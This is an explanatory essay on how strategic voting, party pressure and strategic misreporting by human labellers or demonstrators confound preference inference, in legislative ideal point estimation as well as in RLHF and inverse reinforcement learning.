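# Strategic behaviour as a hidden confound in learning preferences from human actions

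## How preferences are inferred from votes, demonstrations and ratings

Preference inference means working out what people want from what they do. Political scientists use the recorded votes of a parliament or congress to estimate each member's political position. AI developers study the choices of people who use their systems, demonstrate tasks for them or rate their output, and then train the systems on the preferences they infer. Both groups assume a rule for how a person with given preferences would choose, then search for the preferences that make the recorded choices most probable.

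The rule usually assumes sincere choice, which means choosing whichever available option one likes better, without regard to later consequences. People often have reason to choose strategically instead, for the effect on a later outcome, including what a learner infers and then does. A legislator may vote down an amendment she likes because it would cause a bill she wants to fail. A person rating a chatbot's answers may exaggerate to move the next version closer to what she wants. An analyst who assumes sincerity will attribute the effects of strategy to the person's preferences. Strategy is then a hidden confound, because it also affects the choices but the analysis does not account for it.

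Political scientists call their version of preference inference ideal point estimation. *Ideal Point Estimation* (Carroll, 2023), an annotated bibliography, traces the method from Duncan MacRae's 1958 study of the US House of Representatives to its use on courts, political speech, campaign donations and the accounts that people follow on Twitter. Recommender systems also learn from which accounts people follow, so the two fields now share some of their data as well as their logic.

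### The spatial model of voting

The classic data are roll call votes, which record each legislator's choice by name. Clinton, Jackman and Rivers (2004) build the standard model in *The Statistical Analysis of Roll Call Data*.

Put every policy on a line from left to right. (More dimensions work the same way, with more bookkeeping.) Each member has an ideal point x, the position she likes best. Each roll call offers her a Yea position, ζ, for the policy that follows if the motion passes, and a Nay position, ψ, for the policy that follows if it fails. Her utility from either falls with the square of its distance from her ideal point, and a random term stands in for everything else that weighed on her that day:

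U(Yea) = −(x − ζ)² + noise

U(Nay) = −(x − ψ)² + noise

She votes Yea when U(Yea) is the larger. Subtract one line from the other and the x² terms cancel, which leaves 2(ζ − ψ)x − (ζ² − ψ²), plus the difference between the two noise terms. Suppose that difference follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Then

P(Yea) = Φ(βx − α), with β = 2(ζ − ψ)/σ and α = (ζ² − ψ²)/σ.

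Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which turns any number into a probability, with Φ(0) equal to one half. A member is therefore indifferent where βx = α. Solving for x gives the cutpoint, which lies exactly midway between the Yea and Nay positions. The sign of β determines which side of the cutpoint tends to vote Yea, and its size determines how sharply the two sides divide.

The analyst observes only the Yeas and Nays, and must estimate every member's x and every vote's α and β. For the US Senate of 1997–98, with 100 members and 534 non-unanimous votes, that makes 1,168 unknowns. Clinton and colleagues' software starts with guesses about the votes, uses them to estimate the members by regression, then uses those estimates to re-estimate the votes, and repeats the cycle many thousands of times. Educational testers use the same equation, with x as a pupil's ability, α as the difficulty of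 a question, and β as how well the question separates strong pupils from weak ones.

The scale is arbitrary because shifting or stretching the whole line changes no probability, so researchers have to fix it themselves. Clinton and colleagues do this in one of their analyses by placing Edward Kennedy at −1 and Jesse Helms at +1. The method also relies on people making mistakes. If everyone always voted for the nearer option, the votes would reveal the order of the members but not the distances between them. Information about distance comes from how often members stray. *Geometry of Perfect One Dimensional Voting*, a technical note, proves that the ordering can be recovered in the error-free case and includes sincerity in its definition of "perfect" voting.

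Carroll, Lewis and colleagues (2012), in *The Structure of Utility in Spatial Models of Voting*, compared squared-distance utility with a bell-shaped utility curve that flattens out far from the ideal point. The two imply different behaviour at the extremes. For example, a legislator who wants no new fighter jets but must choose between 1,000 and 998 would see an enormous difference under the squared-distance curve and hardly care under the bell curve. Votes in the US Congress fit the bell curve much better, but switching curves had relatively little effect on the estimated ideal points. The noise is a much greater concern in the paper. The model assumes that random shocks are independent of a member's position, and if the modeller drops too much of the structure imposed on the noise, the data no longer determine the ideal points.

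### Ratings and demonstrations

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) means training a model on a reward estimated from people's comparisons of its outputs. A labeller sees two outputs, A and B, and says which is better. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, state the widely used choice rule, which goes by the name of Bradley-Terry. If r is the reward that the labeller attaches to an output, then

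P(A preferred to B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + exp(r_B)).

Dividing the top and bottom by exp(r_A) turns this into 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))). The result depends only on the difference in reward, just as the voting model depends only on the difference in utility. Clinton and colleagues point out that if the noise in their model follows an extreme value distribution instead of a normal one, Φ becomes this same S-shaped logistic curve.

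Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) infers the reward a person pursues from the actions the person takes. A learner might watch someone drive and try to recover how she trades speed against comfort. The usual assumption is that she is noisily rational, or "Boltzmann rational", after a formula from statistical physics:

P(action a) = exp(λQ(a)) / Σ exp(λQ(b)), where the sum runs over all the actions b open to her.

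Q(a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes action a now and acts sensibly afterwards. The number λ sets how reliable she is. When λ is zero she acts at random, and when it is large she almost always takes the best action. With two actions, the formula is again the logistic curve, applied to λ times the difference in their Q values.

| | Roll call vote | Comparison of outputs | Demonstration |
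|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | Yea or Nay | the output a labeller picks | the action taken |
| Inferred | ideal point | reward for each output | reward behind the actions |
| Curve | normal | logistic | logistic, for two actions |
| Left out if choice is sincere | later votes on the agenda | what the model becomes after training | what the learner concludes |

The last row needs clarification for IRL, because Q already accounts for future consequences. The Boltzmann rule therefore allows for a demonstrator who brakes early because she is thinking about the bend ahead. Her options are whole courses of action, and she prefers one to another partly because of its payoff within the task. The rule does not account for any thought she gives to the observer.

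### Whose preference, and acted on how?

Which preference a choice expresses is a separate question from whether the choice is sincere, and the literature on votes has had to be careful about it. An underlying preference is what a person wants for its own sake, before any influence from party pressure, tactics or the learner's presence. An induced preference is the one a person acts on after taking account of party, constituency and other incentives. For example, a senator from a farming state may think farm subsidies are wasteful but vote for every one. That senator has an underlying preference against subsidies and an induced preference for them.

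In *Using Roll Call Estimates to Test Models of Politics*, Clinton (2012) distinguishes a member's true ideal point, x, from the induced preference her votes reveal, x* = x + p, where p is how far outside pressure moves her. Standard methods estimate something like x*, and they estimate even that less clearly if the pressure varies from vote to vote. The induced preference is the right quantity for forecasting next week's vote, but predicting what a senator would do if she were retiring, or if party whips stopped pressing her, requires x. Clinton notes that research on how well members represent their constituents generally needs only their public positions, while some tests of theories about lawmaking assume that the estimates are true preferences over policy.

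An AI developer faces the same choice and has more reason to make it explicit, because the system will act on the estimate in situations where the original incentives may be absent.

### An amendment that would kill its bill

The problem can be seen in a small legislature voting on a bill that would move policy from the status quo, at 0 on a line, to 0.4. A member offers an amendment that would move it to 0.9 instead. The chamber first votes on whether to adopt the amendment, then chooses between the winning version of the bill and the status quo. The median member's preferred policy is 0.3.

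If the plain bill reaches the final vote, the cutpoint is 0.2, midway between 0 and 0.4. The median member is above that, so the bill passes. If the amended bill reaches the final vote, the cutpoint is 0.45. The median member is below that, so the bill fails and the status quo survives. Members who can count the votes therefore know that adopting the amendment will defeat the bill.

At face value, the amendment vote is a choice between the amended bill at 0.9 and the plain bill at 0.4, with a cutpoint of 0.65. A member whose ideal point is 0.8 prefers the amended bill, which is 0.1 away from her, to the plain bill, which is 0.4 away. But a Yea leads to the status quo, which is 0.8 away. She therefore votes Nay to save the bill, and a model that assumes sincere voting places her below 0.65.

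A member at 0.1, by contrast, dislikes the plain bill and dislikes the amended one far more, so he prefers the status quo. He votes Yea on the amendment because adopting it kills the bill. A model that assumes sincere voting places him above 0.65, among the members who strongly want more.

Robin Farquharson developed the idea that voters reason this way, which political scientists call sophisticated voting, in a 1958 Oxford thesis later published as *Theory of Voting*. *Complexities of Majority Voting* (Miller, 2015) explains his method. Farquharson drew a voting procedure as a tree in which each vote is a choice between two sets of the outcomes still possible. A sincere voter compares only the outcomes that are in one set but not the other, and votes for the set that contains her favourite of these. In the example, the status quo is in both sets, so the sincere voter ignores it and compares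 0.9 with 0.4. A sophisticated voter considers which outcome each branch will eventually lead to.

Later theorists called this endpoint the vote's "sophisticated equivalent", meaning the final outcome it will lead to if everyone behaves as expected. *Integrating Voting Theory and Roll Call Analysis* (Clinton and Meirowitz, 2003) shows how this idea constrains statistical estimates. Here the Yea position on the amendment must equal the Nay position on final passage of the amended bill, because both are the status quo. Standard methods ignore this constraint because they treat the positions on different votes as unrelated. An earlier paper, Clinton and Meirowitz (2001), starts from the same idea that a legislator compares what happens if a proposal passes with what happens if it fails, and that the agenda determines what happens if it fails.

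A fair objection to the example is that anybody who wanted policy at 0.9 would seem to have no reason to propose an amendment that was bound to wreck the bill. Austen-Smith (1987), in *Sophisticated sincerity*, proved that if legislators know each other's preferences and also make the proposals, strategic voting under this amendment procedure looks exactly like sincere voting, because legislators use their foresight when choosing what to propose. This limits how often the confound should appear, but the result needs complete information and protects only against tactics on the agenda.

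### Why more votes do not help

Sincere voters also make errors, and the model allows for them. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of 0.25 and the analyst knows the two positions, 0.9 and 0.4. The formula then gives β = 4 and α = 2.6. If the member at 0.8 votes sincerely, she votes Yea with probability Φ(4 × 0.8 − 2.6) = Φ(0.6), or about 0.73. She may well vote Nay on any single vote, against her preference, but over many such votes her share of Yeas approaches 0.73, and the only ideal point that produces 0.73 is 0.8. A hundred votes typically bring the estimate to within about 0.03 of her true ideal point, and ten thousand to within about 0.003.

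If she votes strategically, her real choice is between 0 and 0.4. Her voting is still noisy, but she votes Yea with a probability of only 0.03. An analyst who believes she is choosing between 0.9 and 0.4 finds an ideal point that would yield 0.03 for that choice.

| Ideal point | Voting | Probability of Yea | Where the sincere estimate settles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | sincere | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 0.8 | strategic | 0.03 | 0.17 |
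| 0.1 | sincere | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | strategic | 0.63 | 0.73 |

The estimates have swapped the two members' positions. More votes tighten them around 0.17 and 0.73, so the analyst grows more confident in the wrong answer. Random errors cancel out because they push a member's votes in either direction, regardless of what she wants. But strategic departures depend on what she wants and on the situation, so under the same agenda they push her votes the same way every time. Statisticians call the underlying fault misspecification, here a mismatch between how a learner assumes people choose and how they actually choose.

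*Aggregation*, a chapter of an online Stanford textbook on learning from human preferences, lists habit, fatigue and context alongside strategy as confounds. Its example is a smart pantry that infers that a user prefers Doritos because he eats them whenever they are in reach. Like the error from strategic behaviour, this error will not average out. Strategy differs in that the person responds to the situation on purpose, and so can respond again when someone changes it.

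The arithmetic above overstates the problem for real roll call analysis in one respect, because analysts seldom know the policy positions and instead estimate them from the same votes. Suppose that everyone in the little legislature votes strategically. Then members below 0.2 tend to vote Yea and members above it tend to vote Nay. With left and right fixed by other votes, the software finds a cutpoint near 0.2 and a negative β. It places both members correctly, although the analyst will misdescribe what the amendment vote was about. Clinton makes the general point that if all legislators are strategic, the estimates still reflect their preferences, but over the expected outcomes rather than the texts in front of them.

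The method fails when some members vote strategically and others vote sincerely. Suppose a chamber of a hundred has forty members below 0.2, forty-five between 0.2 and 0.65, and fifteen above 0.65. The forty opponents vote strategically, and everyone else votes sincerely. The amendment wins by 55 to 45 because the two ends of the chamber vote together against the middle. The status quo then survives the final vote, although sixty members preferred the plain bill to it. If all hundred had voted sincerely, or all strategically, the amendment would have failed. No single cutpoint can describe the amendment vote, so the software can either treat it as noise or estimate some members' positions as closer to those of people with whom they have nothing in common.

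In *Farquharson and Fenno*, Denzau, Riker and Shepsle (1985) studied the 1956 US House vote on the Powell amendment, which would have denied federal school aid to segregated states. They concluded that some members apparently voted strategically while others equally able to do so did not. They argue that colleagues understand a tactical vote, but constituents see only the vote, and some members cannot risk having to explain at home why they opposed something their voters support. If that is right, a mix of strategic and non-strategic voting should be common wherever constituents are watching. The evidence from this vote is uncertain, however, because Clinton and Meirowitz tested the same episode with their own method and found no strong evidence that members voting on the amendment foresaw the bill's defeat.

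### Three sources of the confound

The strategic voting described so far arises when a member votes on one question to influence the outcome of a later vote. No vote follows final passage, so there the members at 0.8 and 0.1 vote for the outcome they prefer. An analyst who knows the chamber's rules therefore has some idea of which votes might be strategic.

A case from the US Senate shows how easily tactical votes can be mistaken for sincere ones. Clinton and colleagues estimated senators' positions before and after May 2001, when James Jeffords left the Republicans and the Democrats gained control of the chamber. Tom Daschle, who became majority leader, moved from about the 10th most liberal senator to about the 41st. Trent Lott, who lost that post, moved in the conservative direction, from about 77th to about 97th. Clinton and colleagues interpreted these shifts as consistent with majority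 leaders moderating their policies. But Clinton's later review cites work by Roberts showing that majority leaders sometimes vote with the minority on a motion they are about to lose so that they can bring the question back. A few dozen such votes would make any majority leader look moderate. From the published estimates alone, it is hard to tell how much of Daschle's shift was political and how much was procedural.

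Party pressure can change a member's vote even when she has no later vote to anticipate. A whip pressures her or promises her something, and she votes for the option further from her own position. Clinton's equation represents this as p, added to x. When a party pressures many members at once, their errors are no longer independent, and a model that assumes sincere voting treats the shared pressure as shared belief. Clinton and colleagues warn that the parties will then look further apart than they are, and they offer a model that estimates the pressure separately. Clinton says that nobody can tell from the votes whether such pressure exists without further information or assumptions. Whether votes are public probably matters too. His review cites a study by Hug of the Swiss lower house, where votes that members believed to be confidential differed from votes they knew to be public.

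One source of strategic behaviour is specific to systems that act on what they infer. People who anticipate the inference may act to influence it. Suppose a developer estimates a separate reward for each of two labellers and trains a chatbot on the average. The first labeller prefers style A by 0.5 on the reward scale, and the second prefers style B by 1. The average favours B by 0.25, so users get B. But if the first labeller answers as though her preference were 3, she chooses A about 95% of the time instead of 62%, and the average favours A by 1. Kleine Buening and colleagues define misreporting this way. An honest labeller's answers are random draws based on her true reward, while a strategic labeller's are random draws based on a false one. Both sets of answers are noisy and fit the Bradley-Terry rule perfectly, so collecting more answers from the strategic labeller only gives a more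 exact estimate of her false preference.

People who anticipate how a learner will interpret their actions may also be trying to help it. Someone showing a household robot how to load a dishwasher may slow down and turn each plate with exaggerated care to make the task easier to learn. A learner that assumes she is simply loading the dishwasher may conclude that she values slowness. This error has the same form as the one in the labeller example.

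This source also changes what a developer can do about the problem. A senator would use the same tactics even if no political scientist estimated her ideal point, but the labeller exaggerated because the developer averaged the answers. If the developer had taken the median across a large group, the labeller would have gained little by overstating her preference and might have answered honestly. The learning rule affects how people answer, so a developer who changes the rule should expect the answers to change too.

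## The view that sincere-choice models are good enough

Political scientists who estimate ideal points know that legislators sometimes vote tactically, but many still use models that assume sincere voting. They can argue that tactical votes are too rare to change the estimates much, and that nobody should read the estimates as a member's private wishes. The case rests mainly on the US Congress and does not carry over to the UK Parliament, where, as Carroll notes, votes do not yield meaningful preferences for individual members.

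### How well the model predicts votes

The best-known sincere model is NOMINATE, which Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal introduced in 1985. Researchers fit it to the voting record, then count how many of those same votes it predicts correctly from each member's position and each vote's cutpoint. Over two centuries of congressional votes, with both chambers on one scale, the model gets 87.21% of 16,980,265 choices right, according to Voteview's *"Common Space" DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*. When the chambers are fitted separately, it gets 87.78% right for the House and 86.1% for the Senate, according to Voteview's *DW-NOMINATE Scores With Bootstrapped Standard Errors*. In recent Congresses, a single left–right dimension is enough to predict about 90% of choices correctly.

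Those figures need a baseline, because many votes are lopsided. Voteview also gives the share of errors that the model removes compared with guessing that everybody votes with the winning side. That share is 0.6215 for the joint scale, which implies that the guess alone is right about 66% of the time. If tactics scattered members at random across the chamber, no model with one position per member could remove so many errors.

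But strategic votes can still split members cleanly at a single point on the line. Suppose five members at 0.05, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.8 face the agenda from the earlier example, with a status quo at 0, a bill at 0.4, and an amendment that would move the bill to 0.9. The members make no errors, and other votes have already fixed their order on the line. For each vote, the analyst chooses the cutpoint, and which side of it votes Yea, to classify as many members correctly as possible.

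| Voting on the amendment | Yea on the amendment | Yea on final passage | Outcome | Correct guesses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All sincere | 0.8 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | bill passes | 10 of 10 |
| All strategic | 0.05, 0.1 | 0.3, 0.5, 0.8 | bill passes | 10 of 10 |
| 0.05 and 0.1 strategic, the rest sincere | 0.05, 0.1, 0.8 | 0.5, 0.8 | status quo survives | 9 of 10 |

The model classifies every vote correctly in both the sincere chamber and the strategic one, because in each a single cutpoint separates the Yeas from the Nays. An analyst would have to read the amendment to tell the two chambers apart. In the mixed chamber, two opponents have defeated a bill that three of the five members preferred to the status quo, and the model still classifies 90% of the votes correctly, which is better than its average on the real Congress.

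Pooling votes makes such episodes even harder to see. *The Dimensionality of Congressional Voting Reconsidered* finds that voting on individual bills from 1955 to 2008 usually followed a complex pattern. The left–right dimension looks more dominant as the analyst pools more votes. A model can have an excellent overall score and still do poorly on the few bills where tactics mattered.

### Why legislators might seldom vote insincerely

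If fit cannot settle the question, a theory of when tactical voting is worthwhile might. In *Sincere Versus Sophisticated Voting When Legislators Vote Sequentially*, Milyo and Groseclose (2011) restate an argument from their 2010 paper that tactical votes should be rare. Its two main premises are that legislators care about how they vote as well as which policy results, and that they can change their votes after seeing how their colleagues voted.

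The payoffs in Spenkuch (2014), an early version of *Backward Induction in the Wild*, help show why these premises matter. A senator gets α from voting Yea, whether or not the bill passes, and β if the bill passes, however she voted. If the bill will pass regardless of her vote, she gets α + β from voting Yea and β from voting Nay. If it will fail regardless, she gets α from voting Yea and nothing from voting Nay. In both cases, she gets α more by voting Yea. Her interest in the outcome affects her choice only when her vote decides the outcome, which rarely happens in a large chamber.

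Suppose ten members are torn between the two motives, and the bill needs six Yeas from them. Seven want the bill to pass but would rather have a Nay on their record. The other three want it to fail but would rather have a Yea. The only tally at which nobody wants to switch is three Yeas and seven Nays, with all ten voting to protect their records. The bill then fails although seven of the ten want it. None of the seven can save it by switching alone, because that would bring the total to only four Yeas.

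Bolle and Otto (2021), in *Voting behavior under outside pressure*, show formally that the result breaks down when the number of members in the position of those three equals the number of Yeas needed or is one short of it. Somebody's vote would then be decisive, and no fixed set of votes would be stable. They also find the prediction implausible when members care much more about the outcome than about the record, because everyone would then be voting against their own policy preference for a small reward. The same game has many other equilibria in which members randomise.

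Even where the argument holds and members ignore later consequences, as the sincere model requires, their votes express a preference about how to vote. Those votes could therefore reveal little about which policy the members want.

The argument also depends on the voting rules. Milyo and Groseclose show that if members voted one at a time in a fixed order, a proposal would win exactly when a majority wanted it as policy, and they expect that sophisticated voting would become frequent. The US Senate calls its roll alphabetically, which gives researchers something close to a natural experiment. In the published version of *Backward Induction in the Wild*, Spenkuch, Montagnes and Magleby (2018) found that senators early in the alphabet were less likely to vote with their party's majority. They concluded that early voters defect because they can count on later colleagues to carry the party's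 position. In an earlier version, which used votes from 1857 to 2013, Spenkuch found that senators did not exploit the likely votes of colleagues more than fifteen places behind them, and showed no foresight at all in their first several hundred votes.

Zelizer (2025), in *How Widespread is Strategic Partisan Voting in Congress*, looked for the same pattern and did not find it in the Senate since 2013, in the House or in three state legislatures. Zelizer also found nothing with a more sensitive test on the Senate. After comparing senators' votes on some of the most prominent bills of the past two decades with their constituents' views, Zelizer found no senator who had voted against constituents and decided the outcome. This search was wider than the original one and suggests that this kind of strategy is rare. However, tactics can also influence votes in ways that don't involve voting order.

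### How many amendments have killed their bills

Killer amendments give a more direct test, because they are the textbook case of strategic voting. In *"Killer" Amendments in Congress*, Wilkerson (1999) traced 76 amendments from 1993 to 1996 that people had described as killers. He found that successful killers and identifiable strategic votes were both extremely rare, and he could not attribute the defeat of a single bill to such an amendment. But he measured each member's preferences with NOMINATE itself, so he would have missed any strategic voting already built into those scores.

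Finocchiaro and Jenkins's *In Search of Killer Amendments in the Modern Congress* examines House votes from 1953 to 2004. Of 134 measures that the House defeated on final passage, only 26 had first been amended by recorded vote. In eight of those cases, the amendment had introduced a second issue and split the chamber along a new line. After reading contemporary accounts of the eight, Finocchiaro and Jenkins judged at most five to be killer amendments. These included the Powell amendment and a 1983 restriction on abortion coverage that was attached to a spending bill and led some liberal Democrats to withdraw their support.

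Earlier scholars had proposed five cases from the whole history of Congress, two of them from Jenkins and Munger's work on Reconstruction. All five concerned race. The Powell amendment is on both lists, so together they contain at most nine cases.

Finocchiaro and Jenkins looked for amendments that worked by raising a second issue. They left out the kind in the five-member example, where opponents at one end of a single line join enthusiasts at the other, citing Poole and Rosenthal for the view that this is uncommon. Their first count limits how much the omission could matter, because even if all 26 amended measures had died this way, that would be one every two years.

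Strategic voting can be common even if killer amendments rarely succeed. If a bill's supporters all vote strategically, they defeat the killer amendment, so their strategic voting does not show up in a count of successful ones. A killer amendment can succeed when some members vote strategically and others sincerely, which is also the mixture that distorts ideal-point estimates most. The low counts do support the sincere model, but only because this mixture seldom kills a bill, which is a narrower reason than its defenders usually give.

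Party leaders may also keep a bill off the floor because they fear a killer amendment. Finocchiaro and Jenkins acknowledge that their method would miss such cases. Austen-Smith raises the broader problem that researchers need to know legislators' preferences before they can call a vote strategic, and those preferences are typically private.

### How far the estimates move

A defender of the sincere model can concede that some choices are strategic and argue that this does little harm. Hirsch (2010), in *Theory Driven Bias in Ideal Point Estimates*, tested one version of this claim against a warning from Clinton about "pivot" theories of lawmaking. These theories hold that a bill passes only if certain pivotal members agree to it, such as the member whose vote would end a filibuster. According to these theories, all the pivotal members vote the same way on every successful bill, so an analyst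 who used only those votes would give these members the same ideal point, even if their real positions were far apart. Clinton concluded that such estimates could not logically test the theories.

Hirsch simulated legislatures in which members sometimes err, and found that Clinton's problem appears only in small samples where voting is almost free of error, so it is unlikely to matter for congressional data. Suppose one pivotal member votes Yea on successful bills with probability 0.95, and another, nearer the cutpoints, with probability 0.80. Over five bills, there is about a one in four chance that both vote Yea every time and look identical. Over 400 bills, they would cast about 380 and 320 Yeas and be easy to tell apart. The errors help distinguish members only because they vary with a member's true position in the way the model assumes.

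Many votes in Congress cannot change the law, for example because the president is certain to veto the bill. Gray and Jenkins (2022), in *Messaging, policy and "credible" votes*, tested whether members vote differently when the outcome is at stake, as they might if they cared mainly about outcomes. From the eight years of the Obama presidency, they picked out 582 final votes with a real chance of changing policy, using facts available before each vote, such as whether the other party had supported the bill in the first chamber. They estimated ideal points from these votes, and again from all the remaining votes, including procedural votes and amendments. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.97 in the House and 0.96 in the Senate.

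Those correlations are slightly less impressive than they look, because most of the variation in a polarised Congress lies between the parties. That share is about 87% in the House, based on the party averages and spreads that Gray and Jenkins give and assuming parties of equal size. Two sets of scores that agreed only on who belonged to which party would therefore correlate at about 0.87. A correlation of 0.97 implies a correlation of a little under 0.8 within each party. That is good agreement, but not good enough to treat the two sets as interchangeable when comparing members of the same party.

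The largest gap appeared among Senate Republicans, whose positions had a standard deviation of 0.47 on the votes that could change policy and 0.31 on all votes. Gray and Jenkins suggest that Mitch McConnell, their leader, held the party together on votes meant to obstruct, and that members showed their differences once a law was at stake. When they repeated the analysis for the Eisenhower years, House moderates looked more extreme on all votes than on the policy votes. The differences were again modest, but moderates are often the members whose positions decide what passes.

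Some evidence counts against this view. Martin tested a strategic model on every civil rights roll call from 1953 to 1992 and found that the other chamber and the Supreme Court strongly constrained how members voted. Perhaps such foresight moves whole blocs together, so that the software absorbs it into the cutpoint and still puts the members in the right order. But researchers can also find strategy or pressure where there is none. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal's *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach* shows that one test for party influence tends to detect it even in simulated chambers that have none.

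### Whether an induced preference is the right target

Another defence changes what the estimates are supposed to measure. Bonica says these models order people along whatever dimension best predicts their votes, and that calling this dimension ideology is the researcher's interpretation. Carroll and colleagues likewise allow that their utility curves may be only a convenient summary of how positions turn into choices, "as if" legislators had such functions. On this view, an ideal point was always meant to be an induced preference. The estimate should therefore capture the influence of constituents, party whips and habitual tactics, so these cannot confound it.

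Sincere-choice models are good enough for forecasting as long as incentives stay the same. US health policy shows what can happen when they change. House Republicans voted dozens of times to repeal the Affordable Care Act while President Obama was in office to veto the repeal. Gray and Jenkins recount that in 2017, when repeal could have become law, the House was unwilling to enact the sweeping version it had passed symbolically as recently as 2016. The party settled for abolishing the tax on people without insurance. Although its earlier votes had shown fairly well which side members were on, they were a poor guide to how far members would go.

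The problem is worse for a system that acts on someone's behalf. Suppose a senator's ideal policy is at 0.55, but pressure from primary voters shifts her votes so that they place her at 0.8. A system that uses 0.8 will correctly predict that she votes in public for a policy at 0.9 over one at 0.4. After she retires, she asks the same system to choose between the two policies for her. It picks the one at 0.9, which is 0.35 away from what she wants, although the one at 0.4 is only 0.15 away.

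AI developers often face this second situation. If labellers earn more for agreeing with one another, each has a reason to pick the answer she expects the others to pick. A reward model trained on those comparisons could predict next week's comparisons very well. But the chatbot trained with that reward model will serve people who are not paid to agree with anybody, so the developer needs to know which answers people actually find better.

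Stripping out every incentive would also be a mistake. A farm-state senator who votes for subsidies is doing part of her job, and an assistant that ignored her constituents when advising her would serve both her and them badly. A developer has to decide which pressures are part of the preference and which distort it. High classification success can't settle that decision, because the senator's votes and the model's score on them are the same whichever the developer chooses.

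## Separating party pressure from preference in the US Congress

Democrats and Republicans in Congress often vote as two blocs. Pressure from whips, the party officials who round up votes, could explain this, but the political scientist Keith Krehbiel argued that like-minded people may simply have joined the same party. Two hypothetical chambers, each with five Democrats and five Republicans, can produce identical voting records on a vote with its cutpoint at zero. In the first, every Democrat is to the left of zero and every Republican to the right, so the vote splits along party lines without any whipping. In the second, one Democrat is at 0.2 and one Republican at −0.2, but both give way to their whips.

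Krehbiel (1993), in *Where's the Party?*, therefore counted behaviour as party behaviour only if it was independent of members' preferences. He looked at how the 99th Congress (1985–86) filled its standing committees and chose the members who negotiate bills with the other chamber. Once he controlled for preferences, positive and significant party effects were rare. In *Party discipline and measures of partisanship* (2000), he examined how five popular measures of partisanship respond to party discipline and to a change in preferences alone. A measure that rises in both cases, as a simple count of party-line votes does, cannot be used to distinguish discipline from a change in preferences. In Clinton's notation, where votes reveal x + p, Krehbiel was asking for evidence that p is not zero.

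### Lopsided votes as a baseline

Meeting that challenge requires votes on which nobody applied pressure. Snyder and Groseclose (2000), in *Estimating party influence in congressional roll-call voting*, looked for them among lopsided votes, because a leader who is going to win or lose by a hundred has little reason to use up favours to change five members' votes. They therefore used votes in which the winning side had more than 65% as their anchor, meaning observations that an analyst assumes are free of strategy and uses to fix the scale for the rest.

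They first estimated each member's ideal point from the lopsided votes alone. Then they took the close votes one at a time and fitted a straight line:

vote = a + b × (ideal point) + c × (party) + error

The vote is 1 for Yea and 0 for Nay, and party is 1 for a Democrat and 0 for a Republican. If c is 0.2, a Democrat is 20 percentage points more likely to vote Yea than a Republican with the same ideal point. Snyder and Groseclose took a significant c as a sign of party influence.

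*Estimating Party Influence on Congressional Roll-Call Voting* (1997), the working paper behind the article, reports strong evidence of party influence by that measure in virtually every Congress from 1871 to 1995, with no large systematic difference between House and Senate. In the post-war House, influence was especially common on procedural votes, such as motions to cut off debate, and on budgets, taxes, social security and the debt limit. It was relatively rare on civil rights and on moral and religious issues, and absent on gun control. This is a plausible picture of where leaders press their members and where they leave them to vote with their districts.

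### How sincere voting can produce a party effect

Nolan McCarty, Keith Poole and Howard Rosenthal replied in 2001 that the method would find party influence even where there was none. They illustrated the problem with a legislature of six members who vote sincerely and never err. In a version of their example, the members are numbered 1 to 6 from left to right, and the first three are Democrats. Votes of 5–1 and 4–2 count as lopsided, since four out of six is 67%. Those votes separate 1 from 2, 2 from 3, 4 from 5 and 5 from 6. Only a 3–3 vote separates 3 from 4, and the first stage discards every 3–3 vote.

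The analyst therefore gives members 3 and 4 the same ideal point. On a 3–3 vote, they take opposite sides, and the only recorded difference between them is that one is a Democrat and the other a Republican. The regression attributes the whole split to party, although no party leader has pressured anyone.

Their refereed appendix, *Monte Carlo Analysis of the Snyder-Groseclose Approach*, tries this on a larger scale, with 435 simulated members casting 1,000 votes. The members respond only to their ideal points and random noise. McCarty and his co-authors tested for party effects at the 1% significance level, so a sound method would find them on about 1% of votes. The method's results on close votes depended on how far the parties overlapped and how noisily people voted:

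| Share of each party in the zone of overlap | Little noise | More noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18% | 73.1% | 47.8% | 23.4% |
| 33% | 34.0% | 13.1% | 5.8% |
| 46% | 0.6% | 0.7% | 1.2% |

The method works well in the bottom row. McCarty, Poole and Rosenthal thought recent Congresses were more like the top left corner.

Snyder and Groseclose (2001), in *Estimating Party Influence on Roll Call Voting*, replied that real voting is random enough for the first stage to work. In the six-member legislature, suppose the cutpoint on a 4–2 vote lies between members 4 and 5. If members sometimes err, member 4 will vote with the other side more often than member 3, and over many votes this difference will make it possible to tell them apart. They added that their data include motions that need a supermajority. They counted even splits on those motions as lopsided, and the cutpoint on an even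 split lies in the middle of the chamber.

The simulations partly support the first of these points. Along the top row, as noise increases, false positives fall from 73% to 23%, which is still far too many, and the estimated positions of the middle sixth of the chamber get closer to the true ones.

The second stage has a separate fault, which better ideal points cannot fix. Suppose members are spread evenly from −1 to 1, with all the Democrats to the left of zero, all the Republicans to the right, and no errors. The analyst knows everyone's true position. If k is the cutpoint, the algebra in the appendix gives an estimated party effect of

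1 − 4|k| + 3k²

with the sign arranged so that a positive number means pressure towards one's own party. On a 50–50 vote, k is zero and the effect is 1, the largest possible. It falls to zero when k is a third of the way out, which is a 67–33 split, and is negative on votes more lopsided than that. So in a chamber with no party pressure at all, the method finds a great deal of it on close votes and none, or the reverse, on lopsided ones. The change comes almost exactly at the 65% line that Snyder and Groseclose had chosen for other reasons.

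The false party effects arise because the regression fits a straight line to probabilities of voting Yea that follow an S-shaped curve. The line's errors run in opposite directions on the two sides of the chamber, and party membership also divides the two sides, so the party term absorbs the errors. Cox and Poole (2002), in *On Measuring Partisanship in Roll Call Voting*, isolated this fault by simulating votes without party pressure and using the true ideal points in the regression. The regression still produced party effects on 209 of 500 votes.

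Cox and Poole replaced the second stage with one based on the normal curve and found party effects on 28% of close votes in the 95th House (1977–78). They put the Snyder-Groseclose figure for that House at 56%, but they read it off a graph, and McCarty and his co-authors got only 32% when they replicated the Snyder-Groseclose method on the same House. The correction clearly matters in simulations, but it is less certain how much it changes the findings for real Congresses.

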